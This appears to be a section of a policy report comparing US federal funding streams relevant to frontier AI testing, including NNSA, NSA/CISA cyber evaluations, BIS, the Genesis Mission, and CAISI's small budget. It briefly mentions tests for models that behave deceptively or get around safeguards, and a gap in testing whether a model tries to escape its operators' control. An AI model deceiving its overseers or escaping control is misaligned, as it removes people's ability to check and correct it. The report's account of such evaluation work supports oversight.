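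Reps. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9965, the U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), on July 27 to make testing AI models for nuclear risks a formal program. The Energy Department's laboratories would check whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or behave deceptively, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The deception tests would be relevant to loss of control, which NNSA did not mention when it described its own evaluations. The bill would create the program but not fund it, and the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

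### The 2025 reconciliation law

The Energy Department received much larger and clearer sums for using AI. In July 2025, Republicans passed a reconciliation law, a budget law that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, which provided money outside the annual spending bills. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $3.9 billion from the law for NNSA, including $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI." The $115 million is more than ten times CAISI's annual budget. NNSA could perhaps run some evaluations on computers bought with this money, but that is not the purpose for which the law provided it.

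The law also gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI models for science, AIP reported. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested another $1.2 billion for AI to support supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House requests $32.8 billion for NNSA in fiscal 2027 topline*. Neither sum is AI safety funding, and counting them as such could make CAISI look like a tiny part of a billion-dollar federal program.

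### The Pentagon, the NSA and Homeland Security

The DARPA program on interpretability, control and robustness that the Action Plan recommended has no confirmed public budget figure. Even a large budget would mostly count as spending on reliability research, though some of the methods might also help safety testers.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cyber agency, has a more direct role in testing. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then voluntarily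 give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

These tests are safety evaluations, and they are the strongest support for the view that CAISI's budget leaves out important work. The order also reduces CAISI's role. The Action Plan had put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for cyber risks, but the order does not mention CAISI and only requires the other agencies to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director.

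The order provides no money and applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations," so agencies have to fund the tests from existing budgets or ask Congress for more money. The only cost it assigns is for publishing the order, which the Pentagon pays. The order also told OMB to look for existing grant money for AI that finds software flaws, and told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. CISA may need to spend heavily on these two uses of AI for cyber defense, but there is no confirmed figure for its share of the model tests.

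The annual defense authorization acts do not fill the gap, because they authorize funding but do not provide it. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version in July by 216 to 212, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The version the House Armed Services Committee sent to the floor would authorize $32.8 billion for NNSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. Like the appropriation for Nuclear Threat Science, that total is too broad to show anything about model testing.

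| Program | Public sum, in millions of dollars | Main purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science | 148.0 in FY2026; 200.1 requested for FY2027 | Nuclear threat research, including an unknown amount of frontier model testing |
| NNSA's modernization award | 28.4 for three projects | Emergency systems; one project combines building and testing AI |
| NSA, CISA and Treasury cyber tests | None | Frontier model testing |
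| DARPA interpretability and control program | None confirmed | Reliable AI for defense and similar uses |
| Reconciliation money for NNSA | 115 | Using AI in nuclear security work |
| Reconciliation money for scientific AI models | 150 | Using AI in science |
| Argonne and Oak Ridge supercomputers | 1,200 requested for FY2027 | Using AI in science |

### What classification hides

The NSA's budget is secret. Congress attached the fiscal 2026 intelligence authorization to that year's defense authorization act, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's public *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* leaves the sums for particular programs to classified documents. An intelligence agency could have spent $5 million or $500 million testing frontier models, and the public budget would not show it. The results are probably secret too, with good reason, since a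 reader who knew which of a model's answers about a bomb were wrong could work out which were right.

In June 2026, the White House was still ordering agencies to develop a shared process for measuring cyber abilities. This suggests that they did not already have a mature one, which is some evidence against a very large hidden program. But the NSA may well have been running its own tests before then.

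Secrecy is a weaker justification for the lack of a published figure for AI evaluations at NNSA. The agency publishes how much it spends on nuclear forensics and on understanding terrorist bombs, although much of that work is classified. It could presumably publish a total for AI evaluations without revealing any test questions. Without that total, members of Congress who rely on public documents can't tell whether funding for these evaluations is growing.

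Even if the secret budget is large, the known programs leave some risks uncovered. NNSA's tests concern nuclear and radiological weapons, and the tests under the June order concern cyberattacks. Neither program is designed to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon or tries to escape its operators' control. Other classified programs might cover those risks, but there is no public evidence of funding for such work.

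### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces limits on exports of advanced chips and other sensitive technology, is a useful comparison for CAISI. Both are Commerce Department offices funded by the same spending bill, and the administration and Congress described the work of both offices as part of competition with China.

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. That was $44 million more than the year before, according to a letter to appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The increase was four times the most that CAISI could receive. The White House then requested a further increase of $215 million for fiscal 2027. The Senate committee's November draft would provide $414.2 million, covering about five-sixths of the requested increase, according to a summary by Senate Appropriations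 Committee Republicans.

| In millions of dollars | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request | FY2027 Senate draft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIS | 191 | 235 | 450 | 414.2 |
| CAISI | up to 10 | up to 10 | 27 | no confirmed figure |

The White House asked for a larger percentage increase for CAISI than for BIS. But BIS received an increase in 2026, while CAISI's ceiling did not change. By December 6, neither had received its fiscal 2027 increase because both were operating under the stopgap.

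BIS has reasons to need more money than CAISI, since it has to review exports, investigate smugglers and modernize its computer systems, and its work covers much more than AI. In its letter of April 22, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to provide the full $215 million, citing Justice Department cases involving billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips smuggled into China. A day earlier, the group's coalition had asked for more money for CAISI without naming a figure.

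Export enforcement may reduce some AI risks by making it harder for China to train or run powerful models, but it can't show whether an American model is safe to release. The BIS budget therefore doesn't make up for a small testing budget, though it is evidence that both branches would pay for a national security priority in AI.

### The $5 billion for AI in science

On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced the largest sum of all, more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described it as "Federal commitments" from more than 15 agencies, in the form of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. It listed 18 challenges, from curing childhood cancers to designing parts for nuclear weapons. None is about testing frontier models. One challenge is to use AI to detect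 biological threats early, but that wouldn't show whether a chatbot can help someone create such a threat.

Little of the $5 billion appears to be new money. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American, while total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) also described an effort to redirect federal science spending. At the same hearing, Lofgren asked whether any of the $5 billion was money Congress had appropriated to NSF. Kratsios did not say, and House Science Committee Democrats later complained about this.

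The agencies' own announcements account for only about half of the total. The amounts below come from AIP and from Skinner, who covered the summit for SSTI, an organization that follows science and innovation policy.

| Announced contribution | Millions of dollars | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Defense Department | over 1,300 | FY2027 |
| NSF, 20 automated laboratories | 400 | Four years |
| Energy Department research awards | over 250 | Up to several years |
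| Defense Department | over 200 | FY2026 |
| NASA | over 100 | "Next few years" |
| NSF, call for AI datasets | 100 | Not stated |
| NSF, data centers and planning grants | 83 | Not stated |
| **Total** | **over 2,433** | |

The Pentagon promised the $1.3 billion, the biggest item, before Congress had passed any fiscal 2027 appropriations, which made it the least certain. The rest of the $5 billion may include money from the National Institutes of Health and an estimated value for data and facilities that agencies already had. The White House announcement did not include a full breakdown.

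AIP reported that the largest award among the 278 research projects was $60 million, about a fifth of the money for all of them. The total would then be roughly $300 million, or little more than $1 million per project, which fits the $293 million that *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) had reported in April. Skinner wrote that the projects would share up to $5 billion, an average of about $18 million each, which made the sum seem more immediate than it was.

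Private partners promised more than $800 million on top of the federal money. The Department of Energy (2026) said this included computing credits and access to AI models as well as direct funding. Google promised $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits.

The Pentagon planned to provide $30 million in fiscal 2026 and $150 million in fiscal 2027 for the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing system built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The system could become relevant to AI safety if researchers someday use it to study how AI could help design a pathogen. However, the Pentagon presented the project as part of its contribution to AI for science, so the funding cannot be identified as money for AI testing.

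The administration showed with Genesis that it could move existing money to organize more than 15 agencies around an AI goal, without waiting for Congress to create a new program. The $16 million increase it wanted for CAISI was about 0.3 percent of what it said it had assembled for Genesis.

### The October task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force," led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

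Trump told the group to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. There is no public sign that it has a budget or staff of its own, or any role in testing models.

Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Michael runs Pentagon research and Kupor has influence over federal hiring rules. Together they could lend experts with security clearances to CAISI or help it hire engineers faster. Any money would have to come from their agencies' budgets or from Congress.
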